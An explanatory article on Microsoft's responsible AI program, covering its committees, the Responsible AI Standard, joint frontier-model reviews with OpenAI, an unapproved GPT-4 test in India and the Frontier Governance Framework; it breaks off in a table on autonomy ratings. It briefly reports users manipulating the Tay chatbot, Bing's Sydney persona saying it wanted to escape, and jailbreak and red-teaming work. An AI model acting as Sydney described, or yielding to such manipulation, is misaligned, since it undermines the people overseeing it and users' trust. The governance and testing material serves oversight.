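# Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, Office of Responsible AI and Aether Committee

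## The six principles and the bodies that apply them

Microsoft's responsible AI program consists of the rules, reviews and committees the company uses to decide whether to release an AI product, and on what conditions. It dates from 2016. The program is based on six published principles, which the company applies through an advisory committee called Aether, a department called the Office of Responsible AI, a council of senior executives, and a rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard. Natasha Crampton, who runs the Office, wrote on Microsoft's blog in 2023 that responsible AI means the steps the company takes to ensure its AI systems uphold the principles.

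Principles alone settle very little. Members of a product team can agree that AI should be fair and still disagree about whether to sell face matching to a police force, how many errors are too many, and who has the authority to refuse. Companies and governments had published about 85 statements of AI ethics principles by 2020, according to VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*, which reports on a case study by Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley. Newman says the effort to put such statements into practice began only in 2019.

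That effort is harder for Microsoft because frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, have no defined use. In older machine learning, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), people mostly judged risk for a single model with a defined use. By 2023 Microsoft was selling access to a frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-4, under a program it had designed before such products existed.

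### What the principles require

The six principles, as Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* and an account from the company's IT division, Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, define them, come to this:

- Fairness: a system treats people equitably and does not affect similar groups in different ways.
- Reliability and safety: it works as its designers meant it to, responds safely to conditions they did not anticipate, and resists harmful manipulation.
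- Privacy and security: it protects data, models and people's right to privacy.
- Inclusiveness: it serves people of all backgrounds and abilities.
- Transparency: people can understand what it does, where its limits lie and how it reaches a decision.
- Accountability: people answer for how it operates and stay in control of it.

Safety shares one of the six principles with reliability, which suggests how "responsible AI" differs from "AI safety" as a label. AI safety usually means keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing severe harm, whether because people misuse them or because they act in ways their developers did not intend and cannot correct. Responsible AI starts from a product and the people it affects, such as a loan applicant or a passer-by in front of a camera. The two overlap a good deal, and Microsoft's program has moved towards AI safety with its Frontier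 Governance Framework of February 2025, which covers model capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety. The framework grew out of voluntary safety commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other organizations made in May 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

### Tay, Nadella's essay and the 2018 book

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that learned from conversations with people on Twitter. Users fed it inflammatory material, partly through a "repeat after me" function, and within days it was posting hateful messages. Microsoft withdrew it and apologized. According to IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, the company said it would bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent.

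About three months later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay in the magazine Slate, "The Partnership of the Future". ASU News' *In the news* (2016) describes it as a proposal for rules to govern relations between people and AI. Its rules include that AI must be designed to assist humanity and must be transparent (TechSmart, 2016). Nadella made a similar case at the Aspen festival that June. Asked whether AI would eliminate jobs, he said the real need was "guidelines for the creators of AI" (Huddleston and Murray, *CEO Daily*, 2016).

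IT Pro treats Tay as the wake-up call and the essay as the origin of Microsoft's later policies. The timing fits, but this is a journalist's interpretation, and Microsoft's own 2020 summary, *Our approach to responsible AI*, begins with the 2016 principles and omits Tay. Whether or not Tay led to the policies, its failure is instructive for a program built around intended uses, because users did something its designers had not planned for. The principle of reliability and safety explicitly covers that case, which does not mean that the procedures under it do.

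Nadella's list changed before it became policy. None of the six principles that Microsoft formally adopted in 2018 corresponds by name to his "assist humanity." The principles appeared in a book that January. In the book's launch post, *The Future Computed* (2018), Microsoft asked how to establish ethical principles to protect people and how to govern the use of AI. Microsoft already had a committee to handle that governance.

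### How Aether worked

Aether stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who later became the company's chief scientific officer, founded it with Brad Smith, the company's president, and has chaired it. It drew members from research, engineering, law, policy and sales. Most of the work happened in expert working groups, and the 2020 summary names six: sensitive uses, bias and fairness, intelligibility and explanation, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering practice. (Newman counted seven.)

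The sensitive uses group mattered most for releases. In 2017 it proposed criteria for identifying applications that could injure people, alter their legal status or life chances, or restrict their human rights. Horvitz's *Aether Committee* describes how applications that met the criteria went to a review committee before deployment. The reviewers examined each case in depth, compared it with earlier decisions and wrote guidance for the product team. Novel or difficult cases went on to the full Aether Committee. If a case raised a question Microsoft had not settled, Aether gave the Senior Leadership Team, the company's top executives, a summary and often several options with the tradeoffs of each, and the executives decided.

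Newman's study is the best outside evidence of whether Aether influenced Microsoft's decisions. In *Pandemic is showing us we need safe and ethical AI*, her summary of the study in The Hill, she reports that Aether's deliberations helped inform Microsoft's refusal to install facial recognition in the cars and body cameras of a California sheriff's department. Any employee could raise a concern through an internal phone line called "Ask AETHER". VentureBeat adds that the committee helped write internal policy on defense contracts and had a role in policy on facial recognition in a federal prison. These cases had commercial stakes. But Newman based the study partly on interviews with the leaders of the organizations she studied, including Horvitz, and "helped inform" is a modest claim. Her account establishes that executives listened to Aether in some hard cases, but not how many hard cases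 never reached the committee.

Sources differ on when Aether and the Office of Responsible AI were founded. For Aether, Horvitz and the 2020 summary give 2016; IT Pro and CMSWire give 2017; Newman gives 2018. Horvitz also calls 2017 the committee's first year, so the founders probably set it up in 2016 and it began regular work the year after, which would explain most of the confusion. For the Office of Responsible AI, IT Pro gives 2018, while Horvitz and Crampton both give 2019. The later date is safer because IT Pro also reports that Crampton took charge in July 2019.

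### Why Microsoft added an office

IT Pro says Microsoft created the Office because Aether was a non-binding advisory body that promoted rather vague principles and had no power to make or enforce policy, and its limits soon became clear. Horvitz says, more gently, that Aether helped to "spawn" a new department that put its functions on a more formal footing. The two accounts are compatible. Aether's review process could hold up a sensitive product, but Aether had no general rule for what every team in the company should do before release, including the teams that saw nothing sensitive in their own work. A committee that deliberates case by case also cannot handle large numbers of reviews, and Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026.

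Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019) noted that Microsoft was starting to build ethical checks into its product release cycles, as it had earlier done with security and privacy reviews. Google seemed to be deciding case by case, and had appointed and then disbanded an outside advisory committee.

Crampton was Aether's chief counsel before she took over the Office, and the reviews of sensitive uses moved there with her. The Office also set company-wide rules, assigned roles, organized training and dealt with governments over new laws, which an advisory body could not do. Its staff wrote the Responsible AI Standard with Aether's experts.

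Microsoft dates the first version of the Standard, which was a trial, to 2019. When Crampton spoke to IT Pro in spring 2020, some groups had been piloting it for nearly five months, and she expected it to reach the whole company during 2021. By then Microsoft had been publishing its six principles for three years. Version 2, the one most outsiders know, followed in 2022.

### Who can stop a release

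The IT division's account describes the review process from an engineering team's side. The team registers its system in an internal tool during the design phase and describes the system's purpose. A responsible AI champion, an employee who does this alongside another role, reviews the team's impact assessment, a form that records the system's uses and possible harms. The system then goes through a fuller release assessment before launch. If it involves generative AI or a sensitive use, experts from the Office of Responsible AI, security and privacy also examine it. The project goes live once it has met every requirement and passed every review.

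In addition to the reviews, each division has a lead who keeps the process going and a corporate vice president who is accountable for the results. These vice presidents sit on the Responsible AI Council, which Smith co-leads with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The Council meets quarterly, and a committee of the board of directors receives regular reports.

| Who | Part in the process | Power over a release |
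|---|---|---|
| Product team | Documents the system, tests it, reduces the risks | Can hold back its own product |
| Responsible AI champion | Reviews the assessment, passes hard questions up | Advises |
| Division lead | Runs the process within a division | Coordinates; no stated veto |
| Corporate vice president | Answers for the division's compliance | Presumably can stop it, as the accountable executive |
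| Office of Responsible AI | Writes the rules, reviews sensitive uses | Can hold up a system that needs its review |
| Senior Leadership Team | Takes the most sensitive and novel cases | Final decision, in Microsoft's training material |
| Responsible AI Council | Oversees the program every quarter | Sets direction; no stated part in single releases |
| Board committee | Oversees policy and gives guidance | None stated for single releases |
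| Aether | Studies new problems | Advises |

It is less clear than the table suggests who makes the final decision. An undated Microsoft training module names the Senior Leadership Team as the final decision-maker on the most sensitive, novel and significant matters, and describes champions as people who inform decision-makers "instead of policing". But the module does not mention the Council, and the 2026 report, which describes the Council at length, names no final arbiter for a disputed release. If a vice president wanted to go ahead with a release and the Office objected, the dispute would probably go to Smith and Scott or to the whole leadership team, but this is an inference from the structure.

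Microsoft keeps a list of restricted uses, which settles some cases without a dispute. Its rules for deploying other companies' AI applications prohibit any deployment in a restricted category. While preparing for the European Union's AI Act, the company added the practices that the law prohibits to its internal restrictions.

Everyone in the chain works for Microsoft or sits on its board. The IT division says the Office reports to the board of directors, which would give it some distance from the people who sell the products. Crampton said in 2023 that she reported to Smith. Both can be true if Smith is her manager and the board committee receives progress reports, an arrangement that would give the Office a powerful sponsor but not much independence. Crampton counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft at the time, 129 of them full-time, after the company had closed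 a separate Ethics and Society team.

### What is left for Aether

Aether still advises on problems that the rules do not yet cover. It works mainly through what Horvitz calls Laser studies, in which experts from several teams spend weeks or months on one emerging technology and report to senior leadership. One study examined GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant, before its general release. According to Horvitz (2022), in *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance*, the group found security vulnerabilities, programmers relying too heavily on the tool, leaks of information and offensive content. The study led to more than 30 requests, new safety features and closer monitoring. Another examined a pre-release version of GPT-4.

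Aether is the part of the old structure best suited to frontier models, because a Laser study begins with what a technology can do and doesn't need a list of intended uses. It also has the least formal power of any part. Microsoft's 2025 report mentions Aether as one of several teams that carry out "critical functions" in finding, measuring and managing risk, along with Microsoft Research and the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The company's overview for customers lists Aether under research, and none of the five sections of the 2026 report mentions it.

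Aether may still have its role even though the report does not mention it, since a report on the release process need not cover an adviser. The omission is consistent with a longer shift of work towards the Office. In 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies program, which examines new capabilities such as AI memory and agents that operate a computer, and gives teams early guidance where no formal policy exists yet. Aether did similar work for Copilot a few years earlier.

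## Taking an AI product through the Responsible AI Standard

Version 2 of the Standard, published in June 2022, turns the six principles into 17 goals (Microsoft, 2022). Each goal has a letter and a number, and most have numbered requirements, so A1.2 is the second requirement of the first accountability goal.

| Principle | Goals | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A1 to A5 | Impact assessment, oversight of serious harms, fitness for purpose, data, human control |
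| Transparency | T1 to T3 | Outputs that people can interpret, documentation, telling people they are dealing with AI |
| Fairness | F1 to F3 | Quality of service, allocation of resources, stereotyping and demeaning outputs |
| Reliability and safety | RS1 to RS3 | Safe operating conditions, failures, monitoring |
| Privacy and security | PS1, PS2 | Compliance with Microsoft's Privacy Standard and Security Policy |
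| Inclusiveness | I1 | Compliance with Microsoft's Accessibility Standards |

Nine goals apply to every AI system: all five for accountability, all three for reliability and safety, and T2 on documentation. The goals for privacy, security and inclusiveness are one sentence each. They have no requirements of their own and only refer to other company policies, whose requirements for AI systems are not included in v2.

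Suppose a Microsoft team plans to build a speech-to-text service and sell it through the company's cloud to businesses that want to caption meetings and transcribe customer calls.

### The Impact Assessment

Under A1, the team first fills in an Impact Assessment, while it is still deciding what the product should be. In the template, which Microsoft (2022) released alongside v2, the team lists the system's intended uses. Each one describes who will use the system, for what purpose and where. Captioning a meeting for a deaf colleague counts as an intended use, but a feature such as automatic punctuation does not.

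The team answers the same eight questions for each intended use. They cover whether the system would solve the problem, who might benefit or be harmed, and which groups need attention on fairness. The team also rates how proven the technology is, how complex the task and deployment environment are, and how much control people keep. Later parts of the form cover predictable failures, misuse and uses the team does not support.

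Misuse is therefore part of the assessment, but most of the work depends on the intended uses. This approach suits a captioning service with two or three intended uses better than a text generator, which it fits badly. The template's own example of a complex task is a system that writes prose from users' prompts, and the template acknowledges that for such tasks "there may be no clearly incorrect answer". Yet the team must later define the system's error types and set limits for them.

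Reviewers chosen by the team's own part of the company then sign off on the assessment. A1.2 requires all their approvals before development starts, which makes this the clearest gate in v2. The team updates the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

### Screening for Restricted and Sensitive Uses

Under A2 the team checks its plans against Microsoft's list of Restricted Uses. It also checks whether the use or misuse of the system could meet any of the three Sensitive Use criteria, which follow those that Aether's working group proposed in 2017. Microsoft's 2026 report gives an example of each:

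- Legal status or life opportunities: a system that sets priorities for access to healthcare.
- Physical or psychological injury: a safety alert system in a factory, where a failure could hurt a worker.
- Human rights: computer vision in public spaces, which could limit people's right to assemble.

Captioning an ordinary meeting probably meets none of these, but transcribing a doctor's dictated prescription might, because a wrong dose could injure a patient. If it did, the team would have to report the system to the Office of Responsible AI and meet any extra requirements from the review.

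Those requirements can shape the product considerably. Custom Neural Voice, a Microsoft service that creates a synthetic copy of a person's voice, can clearly be used for both entertainment and fraud. According to Microsoft's launch post for v2, after the service was reviewed, the company restricted who could buy it, defined acceptable uses and added technical checks that the speaker was taking part.

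### Fitness for purpose and the Azure Face case

A3 requires evidence that the system solves the problem it is meant to solve. The team documents how well each model's inputs and outputs represent the intended concepts. It chooses performance metrics and error types, sets Responsible Release Criteria for each, which are the targets the system should meet before release, and then runs the tests. If the evidence fails to support an intended use, the team must close the gap, discontinue the system, or remove that use from customer materials and warn current customers.

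A listener can check speech-to-text output against the words someone spoke, but emotion inference has no such check. Azure Face, Microsoft's cloud service for analyzing faces, included a feature meant to infer people's emotional states. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it was retiring this feature, along with the inference of gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. For emotion inference, Microsoft cited the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, the difficulty of generalizing across uses, regions and demographic groups, and heightened privacy concerns.

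Microsoft described the withdrawal as part of aligning Azure Face with the Standard, which makes it a good example of the rules changing a product. It is weaker evidence that the rules caused the change, because Microsoft also listed Azure Face among the experiences that had informed v2. The people writing the rule and the people retiring the feature were probably working on the same problem at the same time. Microsoft ruled out open-ended customer access to the technology but did not ban it entirely, and promised to look carefully at any other system that claims to infer emotions.

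### A worked example of the fairness goal

Goal F1, on quality of service, grew partly out of a failure in speech recognition. In March 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues published a study of speech-to-text systems from across the technology industry. By Microsoft's summary, error rates for members of some Black communities were nearly double those for white users. Microsoft concluded that its testing had not covered enough of the variety in how people speak. It hired a sociolinguist, set out to collect more data, and wrote the same approach into v2.

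Here is how F1 would apply to the captioning team. All the numbers are invented, although the first test keeps the near-doubling from the study. The team measures word error rate, which is

(words substituted + words left out + words wrongly inserted) ÷ words actually spoken.

First it identifies groups at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older speakers with a regional accent, and checks whether its data represent them. It then sets two targets under F1.4: no group may have an error rate above 12%, and the error rates of any two groups may not differ by more than 4 percentage points.

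The test under F1.5 gives error rates of 10% for white speakers and 19% for Black speakers. The rate for Black speakers is 7 points over the limit, and the gap between the groups is 9 points. F1.6 therefore requires the team to reconsider the design, including the training data and the algorithm, and to consult a lawyer about the tradeoffs. The team collects more recordings and retrains the model, which lowers the rates to 6% and 11%. Both rates are now within the limit, but the 5-point gap is still 1 point above the maximum allowed.

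Under F1.7, the team looks for justifiable factors that explain the remaining gap. Suppose it finds that more background noise in the recordings of Black speakers accounts for 2 of the 5 points. Under F1.8, it documents the results and decides how often to repeat the test. Under F1.9, it publishes the remaining gap and the explanation for customers. The team can then release the service, because nothing in F1.4 to F1.9 forbids releasing a system that misses a target.

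The result depends heavily on the team's choice at F1.4. Had the team allowed a gap of 5 points instead of 4, the retrained system would have passed, and F1.9 would not have required the team to publish the gap. The team may also define the gap as a ratio. Black speakers' error rate was 1.9 times white speakers' before the retraining and is about 1.8 times afterwards, so by that measure the disparity has barely changed, even though the service has improved a lot for everyone.

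### Tools for the tests

v2 recommends three pieces of software for this work. Fairlearn, suggested at F1.5 and F1.6, calculates a chosen metric separately for each group and compares the results, and it includes methods for adjusting a model to narrow the differences. Error Analysis, suggested at F1.5 and F1.7, finds the parts of the test data where mistakes concentrate, such as noisy calls from one region. InterpretML estimates how much each input feature contributes to a model's predictions. It appears at F1.5 and F1.7, and again at T1.2, where the aim is to help people who make decisions based on the output. The same tools recur under F2, which covers systems that allocate things like loans or jobs. Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox brings this kind of analysis together in one interface, but v2 does not name it.

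People may not understand the result of such a calculation. Microsoft's reference guide to v2 cites two studies showing that the company's staff could misjudge what data scientists and non-expert users can understand. Partly for that reason, T1 requires the team to test whether the people concerned can interpret the output.

These tools are at their best when someone can mark an answer right or wrong, or when the inputs are distinct features such as income and age. A chatbot's reply to an open question offers neither. The developer tools that Microsoft describes in its 2026 report are of a different kind:

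- PyRIT supports red teaming.
- RAMPART, introduced in May 2026, turns the failures that red teams find into tests that run again whenever developers change the system.
- ASSERT, released in June 2026, starts from a written rule, such as a requirement that an agent ask before sending an email. It breaks the rule down into kinds of behavior, generates test cases, runs them and scores the results against the rule.

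The shift in emphasis shows where Microsoft's attention has gone, but it is not evidence that anyone has stopped maintaining Fairlearn or the others. ASSERT adds a way to test behavior that no single accuracy figure can measure. It still requires human judgment to write a good rule and decide how many violations are acceptable. The measurements can also mislead. Microsoft's own researchers found that common red teaming metrics, and using one AI system to grade another, can produce unreliable conclusions about safety.

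### The Transparency Note and the work after release

The captioning service is a platform on which other companies build, so T2 requires a Transparency Note. In it, the team must describe what the service can do, its intended uses, the settings in which it works well and its limitations, including uses for which it was not designed or tested. The team must also give evidence of the service's accuracy and explain how far that evidence applies to other uses. The note includes any fairness gap that the team had to publish under F1.9. A hospital considering the service for dictation could learn from the note that the team had never tested it for that use.

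RS1 requires the team to define the conditions in which the service works reliably, such as a range of background noise, and an acceptable error rate under those conditions. RS2 covers failures. For each predictable failure likely to hurt someone, the team either changes the design to prevent it or builds a fallback, and trains the people who will have to respond. For unpredicted failures, the team prepares a rollback plan and documents how long it would take to withdraw the whole system everywhere or switch off a single feature.

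RS3 requires monitoring after release, including channels for customers and the public to report problems. The team repeats its earlier evaluations on a schedule. At least once a year, it also checks the service against the definitions of Sensitive and Restricted Uses and updates the documentation.

RS3.3 deals with uses that the team did not foresee. When the team discovers one, it decides whether the system can support it. If so, the team tests the system for that use and adds the use to the Impact Assessment. If not, it lists the use as unsupported, though this doesn't stop anyone from trying it. The procedure is sensible for a captioning service, whose new uses turn up slowly. But customers of a general-purpose model may find hundreds of uses in the first week, and no team can test and record each one.

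### When a system misses its targets

The consequences of missing a target vary a good deal from goal to goal.

| Requirement | What follows if the system falls short |
|---|---|
| A3.7, fitness for purpose | The team withdraws the use, closes the gap or discontinues the system |
| A5.7, human oversight, and T1.6, intelligibility | The team consults the reviewers and documents a plan for managing the gap until it can close it |
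| F1.6 to F1.9, quality of service | The team reconsiders the design, explains what remains and informs customers |
| RS1.8, reliability and safety | The team reassesses the intended uses and updates the documentation |
| RS3.4, Sensitive Uses with extra quality requirements | The Office of Responsible AI reviews the results and decides how to proceed |

A5.7 and T1.6 are the most lenient. A5 covers whether people can understand, interrupt and override a system. If tests show that operators cannot reliably do so, v2 requires a plan but sets no deadline for carrying it out. For a Sensitive Use, the team must also consult the Office, but this requirement does not give the Office a veto. Only RS3.4 expressly leaves the decision to someone outside the product team, and it applies to a narrow set of cases.

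For F3, the goal on stereotyping and demeaning outputs, v2 requires the team to plan an evaluation, carry it out and publish the risks, but it does not require release criteria. The drafters acknowledged that methods for reducing these harms were less advanced than those for unequal service. Yet F3 is probably the fairness goal that matters most for a system that writes text.

This flexibility is defensible. No single error rate could suit both meeting captions and dictated prescriptions, and the team usually knows its product better than a central office does. An automatic stop for missed targets would also encourage teams to set targets they were sure to meet, while a team allowed to explain a miss may set a demanding one. The Standard acknowledges in F1.6 that it is "seldom clear" how to trade fairness between groups against overall performance. Delay can also harm users, because captions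 that are slightly worse for some speakers may still be much better than no captions.

These are good arguments for letting teams choose thresholds suited to their products, but much weaker ones for leaving out a deadline or any minimum that applies across similar products. Microsoft could have required both without imposing one error rate on everybody. v2 is strict about what a team must measure and write down, but fairly loose about what performance is good enough. How well that works depends on reviewers who are willing to object, and A1 lets the organization building the product choose them.

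### The 2026 Standard

In 2023, before rewriting the Standard, Microsoft formalized a set of generative AI requirements based on it, and over the next two years it added guidance on newer capabilities. The rewrite brings these additions into one structure. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on it, and the company analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The trade press article *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the result on 2 September 2026 in its coverage of that year's transparency report.

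The new Standard separates building AI from using it. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft makes, including custom systems for individual customers. The Deployer Chapter, which has no predecessor in v2, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to outside users through its own products. Under this chapter, a team examines the original developer's documentation and assesses the intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then reduces the risks and records those that remain and its reasons for going ahead. As under A5.7, a team may proceed with a known problem if it explains why.

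The Developer Chapter sets separate requirements for models, platform services and applications. A model's developers cannot know every application it will be used in, and separate requirements let teams assess risks without a complete list. For example, the developers of Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-2 filtered violent and abusive material out of the training data and tested the model's outputs. Before offering the model on Foundry, its platform for AI developers, Microsoft ran a further evaluation and tightened the filters on images involving children. In Bing Image Creator, a consumer application, automated systems also check the finished pictures.

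Requirements also come in two types. Core requirements apply to every technology at a given layer. The first is to "know" the technology, which means identifying which capabilities or uses need further assessment. Scenario requirements apply only in certain cases, such as frontier models, AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. For those conversations, a new policy requires techniques to keep a chatbot from behaving like a human, and stronger safeguards for young people. Systems with the most significant cyber capabilities also face some of the company's strictest measures, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026).

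This is the most important change from v2, because a system's capabilities may now trigger extra rules regardless of its intended use. The older screening process now considers capabilities too. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities, although office work of that kind would not obviously meet any of the three criteria.

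Microsoft appears not to have published the full text of the new Standard. In November 2026 its *Principles and approach* page still offered "The Microsoft Responsible AI Standard" without specifying the version. The full text in circulation is v2. An unofficial copy, AGORA's *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard, v2*, wrongly dates it to 2024. Microsoft has described the structure of the new rules in some detail but not their wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether a team may still release a system that misses its own targets if the team has a plan for managing the gap.

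## Reviewing frontier models, from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Microsoft's own

No goal in v2 requires a team to test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, although a careful team might consider both when answering the Impact Assessment's questions about misuse. The goals also don't address a model that resists correction. Goal A5, on human oversight, is the closest, but it concerns operators who can override a system once they notice a problem.

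Microsoft's categories of restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses, which it also sets out in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* disclosure on the OECD's website, do not cover a model's capabilities. A model can have the ability to plan a cyberattack before anyone has chosen a use for it, so Microsoft needed another way to review frontier models, and it first built one with OpenAI.

### The Deployment Safety Board

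Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft sold access to them and built them into its own products. By February 2023 Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023).

The companies reviewed the most capable models through a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described it in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, which AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates to 26 October 2023. By Microsoft's account, a review went like this:

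1. The companies agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its deployment in a downstream product.
2. Teams from both companies wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, using v2 and OpenAI's experience. They included adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate.
3. The Board reviewed the file. The review included "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model can do.
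4. Microsoft alone then reviewed the model as part of a product, where it could add safeguards and measure their effect.

Microsoft dates these processes to 2021 and says that GPT-4 went through them. The design is sensible because it separates the model from the product, which Microsoft's own Standard did not do properly until the 2026 rewrite. But in describing the Board, Microsoft does not give the thresholds, name the members or explain what happened when the two companies disagreed.

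In Aether's separate Laser study of GPT-4, experts examined the model's capabilities, identified potentially harmful behaviors and gave the product team guidance months before general release, according to Horvitz. They also recommended longer-term research and continuing review.

The clearest example of the final stage, Microsoft's product review, is Bing Chat, the GPT-4 chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023. Red teams worked with OpenAI to attack the underlying model and then attacked the application, while other testers looked for problems that ordinary users might encounter. Microsoft developed ways to measure jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), harmful content and claims that the source material didn't support. It filtered outputs, linked answers to websites, limited the length of conversations and released the product in stages.

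This was a lot of work, but most of it concerned what a chatbot might tell a user. Microsoft's paper discusses testing for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities in describing a July 2023 commitment to arrange outside red teaming of new, highly capable models that Microsoft itself might train.

The testers missed problems even in the chatbot's ordinary behavior. Within days of the launch, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Bing called itself Sydney and said that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of releasing a chatbot based on the unfinished GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

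### The India test

In late 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested a version of it in Bing in India without the Board's approval. This took years to become clear, partly because Microsoft's account changed.

The first hints came from users. After Roose's column, Fortune found that people in India had apparently encountered Sydney months earlier, and one had complained about it on 23 November 2022. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This statement did not rule out a later test with GPT-4, but few readers would have suspected one.

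On 4 June 2024 the New York Times published allegations by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. According to the NZ Herald's copy of the story, Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft tested the new Bing in India without the Board's approval, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He said the Board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely and did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this. He said that the India tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor to the Board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023.

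Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Microsoft had first denied the testing, then reversed course after the whistleblower's report.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker described how the news reached OpenAI's directors, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. An employee took one director, Tasha McCauley, aside and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the reporters that "it just was kind of completely ignored".

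Some details remain uncertain. Farrow and Marantz call the model an early version of ChatGPT, while the other accounts call it GPT-4. Microsoft was also testing older chat models in India, so it is unclear from the November complaint which model was at fault. Shaw refers to a "predecessor", but according to Microsoft's 2023 paper the joint Board itself reviewed GPT-4, though this may only be a difference in names. By Microsoft's own dates, a joint review process had existed for about a year when the test took place.

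The people running the test may have thought it too small to count as a release. That would be a lenient reading of a process meant to examine models before the public used them, and such a process is easiest to skip for a small live test. The reports describe strange behavior by a chatbot, not serious harm. The case is important because Microsoft bypassed a safeguard it had helped to create, and then publicly denied doing so.

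### How much Microsoft left to OpenAI

There is good evidence that Microsoft was early to deal with frontier risk, and also that it mostly left the problem to OpenAI until 2025.

The joint processes predate ChatGPT and, as Microsoft points out, any law or public commitment that required them. In 2023 Microsoft also supported globally coordinated licensing for developing and deploying highly capable models. A regulator could then have checked whether companies had identified and reduced the risks. Licensing can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, so Microsoft's support doesn't prove it was selfless, but it did ask for outside control over the models its own products depended on. Letting the developer do most of the testing is also not negligent, since the developer knows most about how it trained the model.

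The Board may also have had some influence. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, recounts that Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. A committee that approved everything would have approved all three. Breaches also tend to become public, while a model that the Board quietly delayed would leave no public trace.

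Microsoft's 2023 paper refers readers to OpenAI's response for a full account of how the companies handled OpenAI's models. OpenAI was then still developing its own policy on dangerous capabilities. Microsoft published no thresholds of its own until February 2025, nearly two years after it began selling GPT-4. Kokotajlo's complaint went beyond India. He said that safety processes such as the Board rarely seemed to slow anything down.

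Microsoft probably deserves more credit for the design of its model review than for how it carried the review out. It helped set up a review of model capabilities before most companies had one, but relied on OpenAI for much of the substance. In the one well-documented case where the review stood in the way of a Microsoft test, the company ran the test without it.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

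Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) was the company's first public policy of its own on dangerous capabilities. It originally tracked three such capabilities. Two concern misuse: significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and with highly disruptive cyberattacks. The third is advanced autonomy, the ability to do expert-level work, including AI research, without supervision.

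Microsoft first screens a model with difficult benchmarks in six general skills, such as scientific reasoning, tool use and software engineering. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every strong model passes cannot show whether a new model is more capable. It screens the model during and after pre-training (the first phase of training) and again before deployment.

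A model that shows "frontier capabilities" then gets a deeper assessment. The 2025 version defined these as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six skills, or better-than-frontier performance in most of them. Under this definition, a Microsoft model that could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus might never get the deeper assessment if it were no more capable than other companies' best models. Microsoft could reply that such a model adds little to the existing danger, which is a reasonable argument for a lower risk rating but a weak one for skipping the deeper assessment.

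In the deeper assessment, evaluators try to elicit the model's full capabilities. They may fine-tune it, connect it to tools or have several copies work together, assuming the resources a real attacker might have. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The model then receives a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each capability. In cybersecurity, for example, a model that helps a novice with simple phishing rates medium, and one that helps a fairly unskilled attacker disrupt critical infrastructure rates high.

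Models with low or medium ratings can go ahead under the ordinary responsible AI program. A high or critical rating requires further review, tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and safeguards such as refusals or a staged release. Microsoft then tests the model again. If it cannot reduce the risk to medium or below, it promises to pause development and deployment, which is much firmer than most of v2.

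For frontier models, at least, Microsoft has named the final decision-makers, who are the executive officers responsible for AI governance "or their delegates". They receive a recommendation based on the argument that the risk is low or medium, that the marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. No outsider has to agree, although internal auditors and the board of directors oversee the process.

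### Rating a model that works for days

The autonomy ratings are worth going through, because long unsupervised work is what companies now want from AI agents.

| Rating | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | A small number of basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Tasks worth a few hours of human work, with human help when complex errors occur |
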